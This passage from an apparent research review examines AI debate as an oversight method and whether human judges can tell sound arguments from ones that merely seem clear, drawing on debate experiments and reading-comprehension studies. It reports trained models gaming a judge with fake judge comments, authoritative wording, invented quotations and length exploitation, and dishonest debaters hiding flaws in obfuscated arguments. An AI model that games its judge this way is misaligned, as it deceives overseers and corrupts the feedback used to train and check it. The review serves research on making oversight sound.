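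Both 2026 experiments are also limited in what they can show about resolution, because each person judged only one debate. The experiments therefore compared different people, not one person's right and wrong answers. Someone who gives a 6 to everything and someone who rarely goes above 4 might each know quite well which of their own verdicts to doubt, but this design couldn't detect it. The comparison between people is relevant to a supervisor who collects one verdict each from many strangers, but not to a trained judge who decides hundreds of debates.

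### Noticing the trick

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether either side's way of arguing had seemed biased. Of the 297 people who had judged a debate in which the researchers had rewritten one side to add bias, 55% said yes, as did 49% of those who had judged an ordinary debate. Only 88 of the 297 (30%) correctly named the rewritten side, and only 33 (11%) also recognised the method.

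People who correctly identified the biased side were less likely to have voted for it (48% compared with 63%). They may have noticed the trick and discounted the argument. But they answered after voting, and people may judge an argument biased because they have already rejected it.

Either way, noticing didn't help judges find the culprit. Those who noticed were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The rewritten side was telling the truth in half the debates, so a judge who discounts a pompous argument will sometimes discount a correct one. To do better, she would have to work out whether the argument holds without the jargon.

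Experience didn't help judges either. Those who said they were familiar with the method used in their debate were no less likely to side with it. Judges who claimed to know detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who claimed to know little about them. That difference is barely significant, but there is no sign that people who felt they knew the material judged it better.

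### What did the judges understand?

All these results concern judges' confidence in their verdicts, and a judge can be both confident and right without having followed the arguments. Similarly, a judge who gives each side a 50% chance of being right may have understood both debaters and found their cases evenly matched, or she may have got lost early on. Even if her confidence were perfectly calibrated, we couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

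The researchers did check that people had read the material. Liu and colleagues asked what had happened in the story. For one debate, the correct answer was that a valuable necklace had gone missing, and one of the wrong answers was that somebody had cancelled a meeting. Two out of 400 people failed this check, and the researchers excluded another 29 for reading faster than 400 words a minute. Carro and colleagues asked about a point that the debaters didn't dispute, to avoid hinting at the answer. Checks like these can identify people who aren't paying attention, but a judge could pass them without understanding either debater's argument.

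Written explanations come closer to testing a judge's understanding. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges had to justify every final verdict in writing, though the results on confidence come from their ratings. Michael and colleagues' judges could write up to 750 characters per turn, including to tell the debaters how they interpreted the debate so far. A debater could then correct a misreading before the verdict. But judges did not have to explain their interpretation, and a judge who believed she understood the debate would have had little reason to.

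Liu and colleagues analysed their judges' written explanations in the most detail. They invited every judge to explain their verdict, and two researchers classified 242 of the replies by the main kind of reason given.

| Main reason for the verdict | Number of judges |
|---|---|
| Who had the opportunity, or an alibi | 92 |
| Physical evidence | 56 |
| Suspicious behaviour | 38 |
| How well the debaters argued | 17 |
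| A hunch, or no stated reason | 17 |
| Motive or character | 11 |
| A contradiction in someone's account | 9 |
| The judge's own circumstances | 2 |

The replies about the stolen necklace are the most revealing. The culprit was a guest whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a retired colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 2 of the 13 who relied on opportunity. Many of those 13 reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. One judge wrote that the pockets were more persuasive than the marks in the carpet. That judge had evidently considered both arguments and given more weight to the wrong one, much like the judge who accepted the false claim about the width of the toilet's pipe.

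Across all four stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help them. But nearly all the judges who cited it had read one of the two easier stories, and the advantage comes almost entirely from the necklace story. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than those who didn't (63% against 76%).

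The replies also provide a second measure of whether judges know when they are wrong. In 42 of them, the judge expressed some doubt about the verdict. One said there wasn't enough evidence against either of two porters and described the verdict as a gut feeling. After adjusting for how hard each story was, judges who expressed doubt were no more or less accurate than those who didn't. Judges' doubts were therefore uninformative both in their own words and on the seven-point scale, which makes it less likely that the scale was the problem.

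In another 46 replies, the judge seemed to be looking for clues that weren't in the story. These judges had probably lost track of what the debaters had established. But the researchers classified replies by the kind of reason given and the task the judge seemed to be doing, not by whether the judge had described a debater's argument correctly or could explain how its steps fitted together. A judge who writes "the marks in the carpet" might have followed the whole argument about the heels, or might remember only that it mentioned a carpet.

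The experiments also lack self-ratings of understanding. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues asked people how well they had followed the arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges filled in a form about each debate, but only after seeing the correct answer, and a judge who has just learned that she was wrong can no longer reliably say how well she thought she understood.

One of Carro and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a direct test. In it, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, the debate might be about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s, and the second question about whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, a person who learned something from the debate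 should be able to use it to answer the second question.

They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% for people asked about the debated claim, and conclude that the benefit carries over. But the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the similar scores are weak support for that conclusion.

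These 89 people's confidence averaged 57.1 out of 100, almost exactly their accuracy, whereas the confidence of people asked about the claim actually debated exceeded their accuracy by ten points. Reading arguments about the question they were asked may have made the second group feel that they knew the answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people took part in the two conditions and confidence ratings aren't quite probabilities.

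Even a clear success on the second question wouldn't have shown that judges understood the arguments. A judge who now accepts that airlines flew supersonic aircraft can answer the question about the crash even if they can't repeat any of the debater's reasons.

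## How could a false sense of understanding help a dishonest debater?

Debate can work even if the judge understands very little of the subject. But as Liu and colleagues note, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. If she doesn't recognise a flaw that the honest debater points out, she has to realise that she is lost, so that she can ask another question or avoid giving a confident verdict.

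A judge with a false sense of understanding is less likely to take an objection to a step seriously, because she thinks she has already seen why the step holds. She is also less likely to say she is lost, because she doesn't feel lost.

### What is "I follow this" worth?

Suppose a judge reads 200 arguments, half of them sound and half with a flaw that makes them fail. She says "I follow this" whenever she thinks she can see why every step supports the next. In this invented example, she says it for 90% of the sound arguments and 80% of the flawed ones. The chance that an argument is sound, given that she says she follows it, is

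90 / (90 + 80) = 53%

The chance that the argument was sound was 50% before she said anything, so her report is almost worthless. If she said it for only 30% of the flawed arguments, the chance would be 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%.

| Says "I follow this" for sound arguments | Says it for flawed arguments | Chance of soundness if she says it | Chance of soundness if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
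| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

Clearer arguments from honest debaters wouldn't help much. If the judge followed every sound argument but still said "I follow this" for 80% of the flawed ones, the chance that an argument was sound when the judge claimed to follow it would rise only from 53% to 56%.

The 80% also depends on which flawed arguments the judge reads, and a dishonest debater chooses those. If it can predict which of ten bad arguments she will think she follows, it will use that one. The honest debater can also choose its argument with the judge in mind, but it has to choose a sound one. In the last row of the table, the dishonest debater's selection has so strong an effect that the judge's feeling of following an argument is weak evidence against it.

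### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives a reason to expect what the last row describes. People don't have time to investigate everything thoroughly, so they need a quick sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such sign. We keep thinking about something while it confuses us and move on once it seems clear.

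Ylikoski also thinks that the feeling of understanding can lead scientists to stop investigating too soon. Nguyen adds that someone else can deliberately produce this feeling so that we stop investigating before we find the flaw.

Someone who understands a subject can easily sort new cases, see how facts connect and produce explanations. A system of ideas that makes these things feel easy will therefore feel like understanding, even if its explanations are false. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation for almost any event, and the simple numerical scores that institutions use to rank complicated things.

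A dishonest debater has two advantages over an honest one. A false account only has to seem clear until people stop looking, and the dishonest debater can leave out anything awkward. For example, an honest debater explaining why water poured in slowly won't flush a toilet has to explain the siphon, which is the hard part, while a dishonest debater can choose whichever story is easiest to follow.

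Reber and Unkelbach (2010), whom Nguyen cites, concluded that trusting what is easy to understand works well as long as most of the claims people encounter are true. But two debaters who defend opposing answers can't both be right, so at least half of the answers a debate judge reads are wrong.

People can also learn to distrust a feeling that keeps misleading them, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Nguyen points out that people discover a theory of bridge-building is bad when the bridges fall down, but a lay person has no such test for moral questions and many scientific ones. A debate judge may likewise never learn which of the verdicts that seemed clear to her were wrong.

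Nguyen presents the link between feeling that something is clear and ceasing to think about it as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. The feeling of clarity is also only one of the signals people use to decide when to stop. A judge might feel that an argument is clear and still keep examining it because the verdict matters a lot.

### What happens when training rewards convincing the judge

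A debater can benefit from judges' false sense of understanding without intending to, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever won. If judges vote for arguments they think they follow, the model will learn to produce such arguments, whether or not they are sound.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found that even a very simple mathematical model of debate gives debaters incentives to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing. Outside debate, according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, known biases in human judgment also distort the feedback that developers use to train AI systems. One of their examples is people's habit of stopping at the first option that seems good enough, which is close to what Nguyen describes.

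Liu and colleagues showed that rewritten arguments could sway human judges, but they told a model how to rewrite them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what models learned without instructions on how to persuade. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

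In the baseline condition, one model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in favor of the solution. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its solutions contained authoritative language, claims that problems were flawed, and comments written to look like the judge's own. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions included these fake judge comments.

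Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge hadn't changed, so the solutions it was reading must have caused this. It investigated arguments less when they needed more investigation, which is what Nguyen fears people will do, although a language model may not have anything like a feeling of clarity.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. The critic's two-point improvement is modest, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

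These benefits depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. But a limit of 150 words or less can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

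The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, such as inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also became more aggressive.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a judge recognises flaws. The researchers trained critics using the correct answers. The critics learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was their only task, but they improved only slowly when they had to convince the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

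A human judge might resist some of these tricks, especially comments written to look like her own, but she might fall for others that don't work on a model. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate because a disputed step usually has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that it may be much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when the question is about values or has no clear answer.

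### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because he could count the primes himself. An honest debater can't always find the error so easily. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report testing debate with human debaters and judges, and finding that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

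Their simplest illustration involves RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A mathematical test can show that it is the product of smaller numbers without finding any of them, and finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that it has no smaller prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can say that at least one of these claims must be false, but it can't reliably say which unless it can find a factor.

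The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error it can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that its own proof is much easier to check. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, such as one about an iceberg. For all of these, it seemed possible to make obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

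A judge who checks a few steps of a long argument at random will probably miss a single flaw. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 gives her a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 are wrong, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong.

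In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. They think this requirement is probably unreasonable, and Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when their confidence was high.

An obfuscated argument is different from one that merely seems clear to the judge.

| | Obfuscated argument | Argument that only seems clear |
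|---|---|---|
| Can the honest debater locate the flaw? | No | Yes |
| Does the judge misjudge her own understanding? | Not necessarily. She may understand every step she reads and know that she can't check the rest. | Yes. She thinks she sees why a step holds when she doesn't. |
| What would help? | Rules under which the honest debater can win without finding the flaw | An objection that she understands, or some other way of noticing her mistake |

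Even a judge who knew exactly how well she understood an obfuscated argument would have trouble with it, but a false sense of understanding could make the problem worse. If the honest debater can only say that the argument is wrong somewhere, and the judge feels she has followed all of it, she will probably believe it.

Researchers have since proposed a way for the honest debater to win without finding the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to pick out the false one. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. In earlier versions of this kind of debate, a dishonest debater could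 use little computation to set its opponent a problem that was practically impossible to solve.

One of the assumptions is stability, roughly meaning that small changes in the inputs don't drastically change the result. An argument that collapses because one step in a thousand is wrong isn't stable. Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that it may be impossible to prove stability and calls for tests with people, since nobody had yet tested the protocol. Irving thinks most experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so it isn't reassuring that they haven't found many.

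Even if the assumptions hold, somebody still has to judge the small claims correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a requirement separate from solving obfuscated arguments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes people's systematic errors as a weak point of debate and offers protocol changes as only a partial remedy. If judges consistently think they understand a certain kind of claim when they don't, prover-estimator debate won't correct them.

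### What an honest opponent can do

The best argument for debate is that the judge doesn't have to discover her own misunderstandings. The readers in Glenberg and colleagues' study missed contradictions because nothing alerted them. An honest debater can quote the two conflicting sentences side by side and explain why they can't both be true. Even if the judge felt sure she understood the text, she now only has to follow the objection.

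The judge may not have to follow much else, either. The dispute about prime numbers depended on whether 91 is prime. A dishonest debater can make a long argument feel clear, but will find it much harder to convince a judge that 91 is prime when she has just multiplied 7 by 13.

This narrowing is especially useful because people make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse a person who questions a single AI system and may get some of the checks wrong. They show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check requiring the same total effort, if splitting the work makes each check easy enough.

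But more checks also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the AI answers every question adequately and the person gets each check right 95% of the time. If a claim must pass ten checks before she accepts it, the chance that she accepts a true one falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If an honest debater can identify the one step worth checking, the person needs to make only one check instead of ten.

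Opponents can also challenge vague statements that a judge only thinks she understands. In a version of debate that Barnes and Christiano call cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument was disputed later. A dishonest debater must therefore commit to a precise meaning early or risk contradicting itself, and the opponent can show any contradiction to the judge.

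Some evidence suggests that objections help. Besides Kenton and colleagues' training results, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in tests on code and logic, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. This fits the idea that a judge mainly needs someone to show her where to look.

The same work recommends finding out whether the judge uses the critique to check the argument or takes the critic's word for it. A judge who takes the critic's word could do well while critics are honest and then fail badly when one isn't. The dishonest debater can also tell the judge that she has missed something. If she can't check either objection, she will have to choose between them by how clear and convincing they feel.

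Small steps can also be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

The judge also has to understand why the small step matters, as she did in the debate about prime numbers. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about human-moderated debate between AI systems, expresses a more ambitious hope that whenever people rely on an answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct. Checking one step may be enough for a correct verdict, but it doesn't provide that full understanding.

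A good test of this defence of debate would measure how often judges still accept a flawed step after an honest debater has explained what is wrong with it. Suppose half of the disputed steps are sound, and the judge accepts 90% of the sound ones even when a dishonest debater objects to them. If honest objections reduce her acceptance of flawed steps from 80% to 30%, the chance that a step she accepts is sound rises from 53% to 75%. Debate would then have made her judgment much more useful without making her any better at telling how well she understands the argument. If she still accepts nearly 80% of the flawed steps, the honest objections have hardly helped.

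## Does restating an argument reveal what a person has not understood?

If a judge has misunderstood an argument and no debater corrects her, she might still notice the mistake when she tries to restate the argument. The woman with the lavatory found the gap in her understanding in a similar way. But some ways of restating an argument require very little understanding.

### Four ways to restate an argument

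Suppose an ice cube is floating in a glass of water full to the brim, and two debaters disagree about whether the glass will overflow when the ice melts. The honest debater says it won't, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water. When the ice melts, it becomes that same weight of water and takes up exactly as much room as the water it had pushed aside, so the level stays the same.

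The judge finds this argument convincing and thinks she has followed it. The table shows how she does when asked to restate it in four different ways.

| What she has to do | What she says | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the argument | The debater's own sentences, in order | Yes |
| Summarise it | "The melted ice just fills the space the ice was taking up in the water." | Yes |
| Explain why a step follows. Part of the ice sticks out above the water, so why doesn't that part raise the level? | "It's too small to matter." | No |
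| Apply the argument to a new case. What if the ice is resting on a stone that sticks out of the water? | "The level stays the same, because melting ice doesn't raise it." | No |

The ice above the surface does matter. Ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, and floating ice shrinks on melting by exactly the amount that was sticking out. This is because the melted ice weighs the same as the water it had pushed aside, and equal weights of water take up equal room. The ice on the stone isn't floating, so it hasn't pushed any water aside. When it melts, all of its water is added to the glass, which overflows.

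A supervisor who had asked only for a summary would have concluded that the judge understood the argument. The judge would probably have thought so too, because she could write the summary without considering the ice above the surface.

A person may also succeed at one of the last two tasks and fail at the other. For example, someone who has read that melting glaciers raise the sea level might answer the question about the stone correctly without being able to explain the original argument.

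Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, distinguish three things that readers store in memory: the words of a text, the claims they express, and a model of the situation, which connects the claims with each other and with what the reader already knows. The judge can repeat the debater's argument if she remembers the words, and she can often summarise it if she remembers the claims, but she needs a model of the glass to answer the question about the stone.

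Restating an argument could help the judge by revealing that she has misunderstood something or by repairing the misunderstanding. If she hears herself say "It's too small to matter" and realises that she is guessing, she has learned that she doesn't understand the argument, but she still doesn't know why the glass doesn't overflow. Experiments on reading can measure the two effects separately. An exercise that reveals misunderstandings should bring people's ratings of their own understanding closer to their test scores, and one that repairs misunderstandings should raise the scores.

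### Summaries written from memory

Thiede and Anderson (2003), in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, had college students read several texts. One group summarised each text immediately after reading it. A second group read all the texts before summarising any of them. A control group wrote no summaries. All the students rated how well they had understood each text and then took a test on it.

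The table gives results for the delayed and control groups from two experiments, as Prinz and colleagues report them. Accuracy here is the correlation between a student's ratings and test scores across the texts.

| Experiment | Accuracy with delayed summaries | Accuracy without summaries | Test score with delayed summaries | Test score without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
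| 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Students who wrote no summaries judged their own understanding about as badly as the average reader, whose correlation is 0.24. Those who wrote delayed summaries did much better, with a correlation of 0.60. This means that a student in the delayed group would correctly pick which of two texts she had understood less well about 80% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with 64% for a student in the control group. But the two groups had similar test scores, so writing the summaries helped students identify the texts they hadn't understood without helping them understand those texts.

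Students who summarised each text immediately after reading it judged their own understanding far less accurately than those who waited. Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, found the same with 87 students, whose ratings became more accurate only if they summarised after a delay.

The usual explanation is that people forget the words and individual claims of a text quite quickly but retain their model of the situation for longer. Someone who summarises a text immediately can use sentences still fresh in her mind, including ones she never understood. The summary comes easily, and she takes this as a sign that she understood the text. A few minutes later, she has forgotten many of those sentences and has to reconstruct the argument from her model of the situation, so she is much more likely to notice if the model is incomplete.

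Two findings support this explanation. Anderson and Thiede found that students who wrote immediate summaries tended to rate their understanding by the details of the text, while those who waited relied more on its gist. In *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use* (2010), most students said they judged their understanding by how much they could recall, whether or not they had written a summary. This was a good guide only for students who had written one after a delay, because by then how much they could recall depended more on what they had understood.

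In *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) had people list keywords for each text instead of summarising it. They found that the important delay was the one between reading and writing, and that readers had to produce the keywords themselves. Readers didn't judge their own understanding more accurately if they simply rated it later, thought about the text after a delay, or read keywords that somebody else had chosen.

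Expecting to explain a text doesn't seem to be enough either. Prinz and colleagues found only one suitable study of explaining texts to others, so they left the technique out of their meta-analysis. In that study, students who explained each text after reading it judged their understanding more accurately than students who expected to explain the texts but never had to. So a judge will probably learn more about her own understanding from explaining an argument than from being told she may have to explain it later.

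A debate judge usually has the transcript in front of her, so she can still see the exact wording after a delay. If she summarises the argument about the ice with the transcript open, she can copy the phrase "its own weight of water" without asking herself what weight has to do with the water level. Hiding the transcript for a few minutes and having her restate the argument from memory might therefore help. This is an inference, because these experiments varied the delay, not whether people could see the text.

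If the transcript is hidden, a judge who understood an argument might forget one of its steps and conclude that she had never understood it. She should therefore be able to reread the transcript after writing her restatement. If the step then makes sense to her immediately, and she can say why it follows, she had probably only forgotten it.

### Finding a gap and filling it

Prinz and colleagues combined 28 comparisons, with 2,236 participants in total, between people who did some exercise and people who did none. The exercises included delayed summaries and several others that might help a judge. The table gives the average effects as Hedges's *g*, which is very similar to Cohen's *d*. The first column of effects shows how much better people became at telling which texts they had understood, and the second shows how much their test scores rose.

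| Exercise | Comparisons | Effect on accuracy of self-ratings | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising after a delay | 6 | 0.49 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Listing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | 2 | 0.72 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | 2 | 0.34 (not significant) | 0.37 (not significant) |
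| Drawing a map of how the ideas connect | 2 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Reading the text twice | 6 | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Expecting questions that require inferences | 3 | 0.84 | 0.36 (not significant) |

On average, all the delayed exercises revealed gaps in understanding but did not fill them. This isn't surprising, because finding that you can't reconstruct an argument from memory teaches you nothing new about the argument. In one comparison, students scored slightly lower on the tests when they wrote delayed summaries than when they wrote none, perhaps because the extra work tired them.

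The reader has to go back to the text to repair the gap. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, had students list five keywords that captured the essence of each text. At first, students who did this after a delay scored no better on the tests than students who wrote no keywords. But they judged their understanding more accurately, so they chose better what to reread and learned more. A judge could also go back to the step she couldn't explain in the argument about the ice, or ask the debater about it.

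Restating a text doesn't always help people find what they have not understood. In *The Effects of Immediate and Delayed Summarizing on Judgments of Learning*, a master's thesis, Ma (2008) had students read three news articles of 600 to 700 words. Some summarised each article immediately, some after reading all three, and some not at all. They could then reread any of the articles. Ma excluded students who hadn't made a plausible effort, and among the remaining 69, the three groups' test scores didn't differ detectably. Ma suggests that the texts or the tests may have been too hard, and that people may need practice before they can judge their understanding well. With only about 23 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

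Ma also gave the students a fourth article to see whether those who had written summaries would study it more effectively, but she found no sign that they did. According to her thesis, Anderson and Thiede's students hadn't carried the benefit over to new texts either. If the same is true of debate judges, restating one argument won't teach a judge to check her understanding of the next, so she will have to restate each argument that matters.

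The results for delayed summaries also varied between groups of readers. The accuracy of college students who had to take a remedial reading course rose from 0.08 to 0.48, so weak readers can benefit too. Primary-school children didn't benefit at all, perhaps because their summaries were too poor to help them judge what they had understood. Prinz and colleagues found signs that researchers had left some disappointing results unpublished, but correcting for this lowered the average effect of all the exercises on accuracy only from 0.46 to 0.41.

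#### Explaining each step

Of these exercises, explaining a text to oneself is closest to having a judge say how each step of an argument supports the next. Readers stop along the way to say what a passage means and how it fits with the rest. The evidence that this makes people's self-ratings more accurate is inconsistent. In one experiment, self-explaining raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.46, but in a very similar one, accuracy was 0.18 without self-explaining and −0.05 with it.

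Prinz and colleagues suggest that reading and explaining at the same time may have overwhelmed the readers in the second experiment. Results were consistently positive when people explained a text to themselves during a second reading. A judge might therefore do better to read the whole debate before explaining its steps than to stop and explain after every sentence on a first reading.

The effort of explaining an argument can mislead a judge about how well she understands it. People tend to assume they have learned little when a task feels difficult, although difficulty is a poor guide to how much they have learned. This is another reason a judge might lower her rating for a sound argument with many steps. In one experiment, readers who drew what each passage described could also judge their understanding by the quality of the drawing, which was a much better guide than effort. A written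 explanation might help a judge in the same way, if she looks at what she has written and doesn't just remember how hard it was to write.

#### Drawing the connections

Drawing a map of how the ideas connect is the only exercise in the table that reliably improved test scores. The reader writes the main ideas on a page and draws lines to show which ones are related and how. In one experiment, people who made their own maps judged their understanding more accurately than a control group, but people who received finished maps did not.

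This seems promising for debates, because an argument consists largely of such connections. To map the argument about the ice, the judge would have to draw a line from the claim that two amounts of water weigh the same to the claim that they take up the same space. She could hardly do this without thinking about why weight matters. But there were only two experiments, with a few dozen people in each, and the participants needed extensive training before they could draw useful maps. The experiments also used ordinary expository texts, so they didn't test whether a map helps someone notice a line that shouldn't be there.

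#### Knowing what counts as understanding

The largest effect on accuracy came from telling people what kind of test to expect. In one experiment, researchers told some students that the questions would require drawing inferences, and gave them examples based on practice texts. The correlation between these students' ratings and their scores on such questions was 0.53, compared with 0.16 for students who knew only that there would be a test. Students who expected questions about details predicted their scores on detail questions better than their scores on inference questions.

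The instructions also worked when students received them after reading the texts, so the instructions must have changed how students judged their understanding rather than how they read. Without such instructions, readers tend to assume that understanding a text means remembering what it says.

All three comparisons come from one paper, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the method is easy to use. Before the debate, somebody could show the judge an example like the question about the stone and tell her that understanding an argument means being able to answer such questions. People who got similar instructions from Meyers and colleagues gave lower first ratings, whereas the readers in these experiments became better at telling which texts they had understood.

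### Restating compared with applying

Most of these studies compare one kind of restatement with doing nothing. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, compared restating an explanation with applying it to new cases. Their participants were trainee primary-school teachers at a German university, most with little background in physics. They watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy, which explained, for example, that energy can change form but the total amount stays constant. They then rated their understanding on a five-point scale.

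In the first study, 88 students next spent up to 30 minutes applying the ideas in the video to a car driving uphill and a wind turbine powering a lamp. Their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30 (*d* = 0.69). Another 96 students only watched the video, and their average rating was 3.59. The two groups got 49% and 50% of the answers right on a multiple-choice test on energy. The task therefore made students less confident but did not improve their test scores.

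The second study added a group who restated the video. They named and explained the four properties of energy it described, went through its bicycle lamp example again, and described its diver example in their own words.

| Group | People | Rating after the video | Rating after the task | Test score a month before | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the video | 36 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 44% | 60% |
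| Applied it to new cases | 30 | 3.57 | 3.21 | 41% | 57% |
| Only watched it | 35 | 3.57 | no task | 29% | 49% |

Applying the explanation lowered students' ratings by 0.36 points, and restating it lowered them by 0.17. One would expect this if the second group restated the video without noticing what they hadn't understood, like the judge who could summarise the argument about the ice but not apply it.

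Neither task seems to have repaired much. Scores rose by 16 percentage points in both groups that did a task and by 20 points among those who only watched the video. The last group started well behind, so it had more to gain. (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's discussion says that this group knew more beforehand, but their own figures show that it knew less.)

The students could rewatch the video while working on the tasks, much as a judge can consult a transcript. But they didn't learn more than the others did. Perhaps few of them went back to the video, or they didn't know what to look for.

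There are two reasons to be cautious about the fall in ratings. The students who only watched the video rated themselves once before the test, so some of the fall in the other groups could have come from rating twice. Some questions also changed. After the video, students said whether the video had been easy to understand, and after the task, whether the task had. A student who found the wind turbine task difficult could have given a lower rating without changing her mind about how well she understood energy. This would affect the harder task more, so it could also explain part of the difference between applying and restating.

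It is also unclear whether the students' ratings became more accurate. In the first study, the correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.36 for students who did the task and 0.21 for those who didn't, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between groups of about 90. Among the lower-scoring half of the students, who most needed to find out that they hadn't understood, ratings and scores were essentially unrelated in both groups. In the second study, the correlations after the tasks were 0.26 for applying and 0.17 for restating, and neither was significant.

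About a month later, students who had done either task judged their own understanding considerably better than those who had only watched the video, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.03. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer suggest that people may need time to judge realistically what they know. But fewer than half of the students returned for this session, 31 who had done a task and 17 who had only watched the video, so the difference may again be due to chance. The video-only students also gave the lowest ratings by then, 2.49 on average, so people can lose confidence in their understanding without doing a task.

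The study provides some evidence that applying an explanation makes people doubt their understanding more than restating it does, but much weaker evidence that they doubt the right things. The restating task mostly asked students to summarize the video, with the video available to them. The result might have been different if they had worked from memory or had to explain why each of the video's claims was true.

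### Restating an argument to someone who knows it

Like the people who drew unrideable bicycles for Lawson, a judge who restates an argument alone may not notice that she has a step wrong. If she believes, for example, that the ice above the surface is too small to matter, she can give that as her answer and has no reason to question it.

A restatement can reveal a misunderstanding to another person even when the writer remains sure that she understands. Prinz and colleagues point out that a teacher can check a written summary, whereas rereading a text leaves nothing for anyone else to check.

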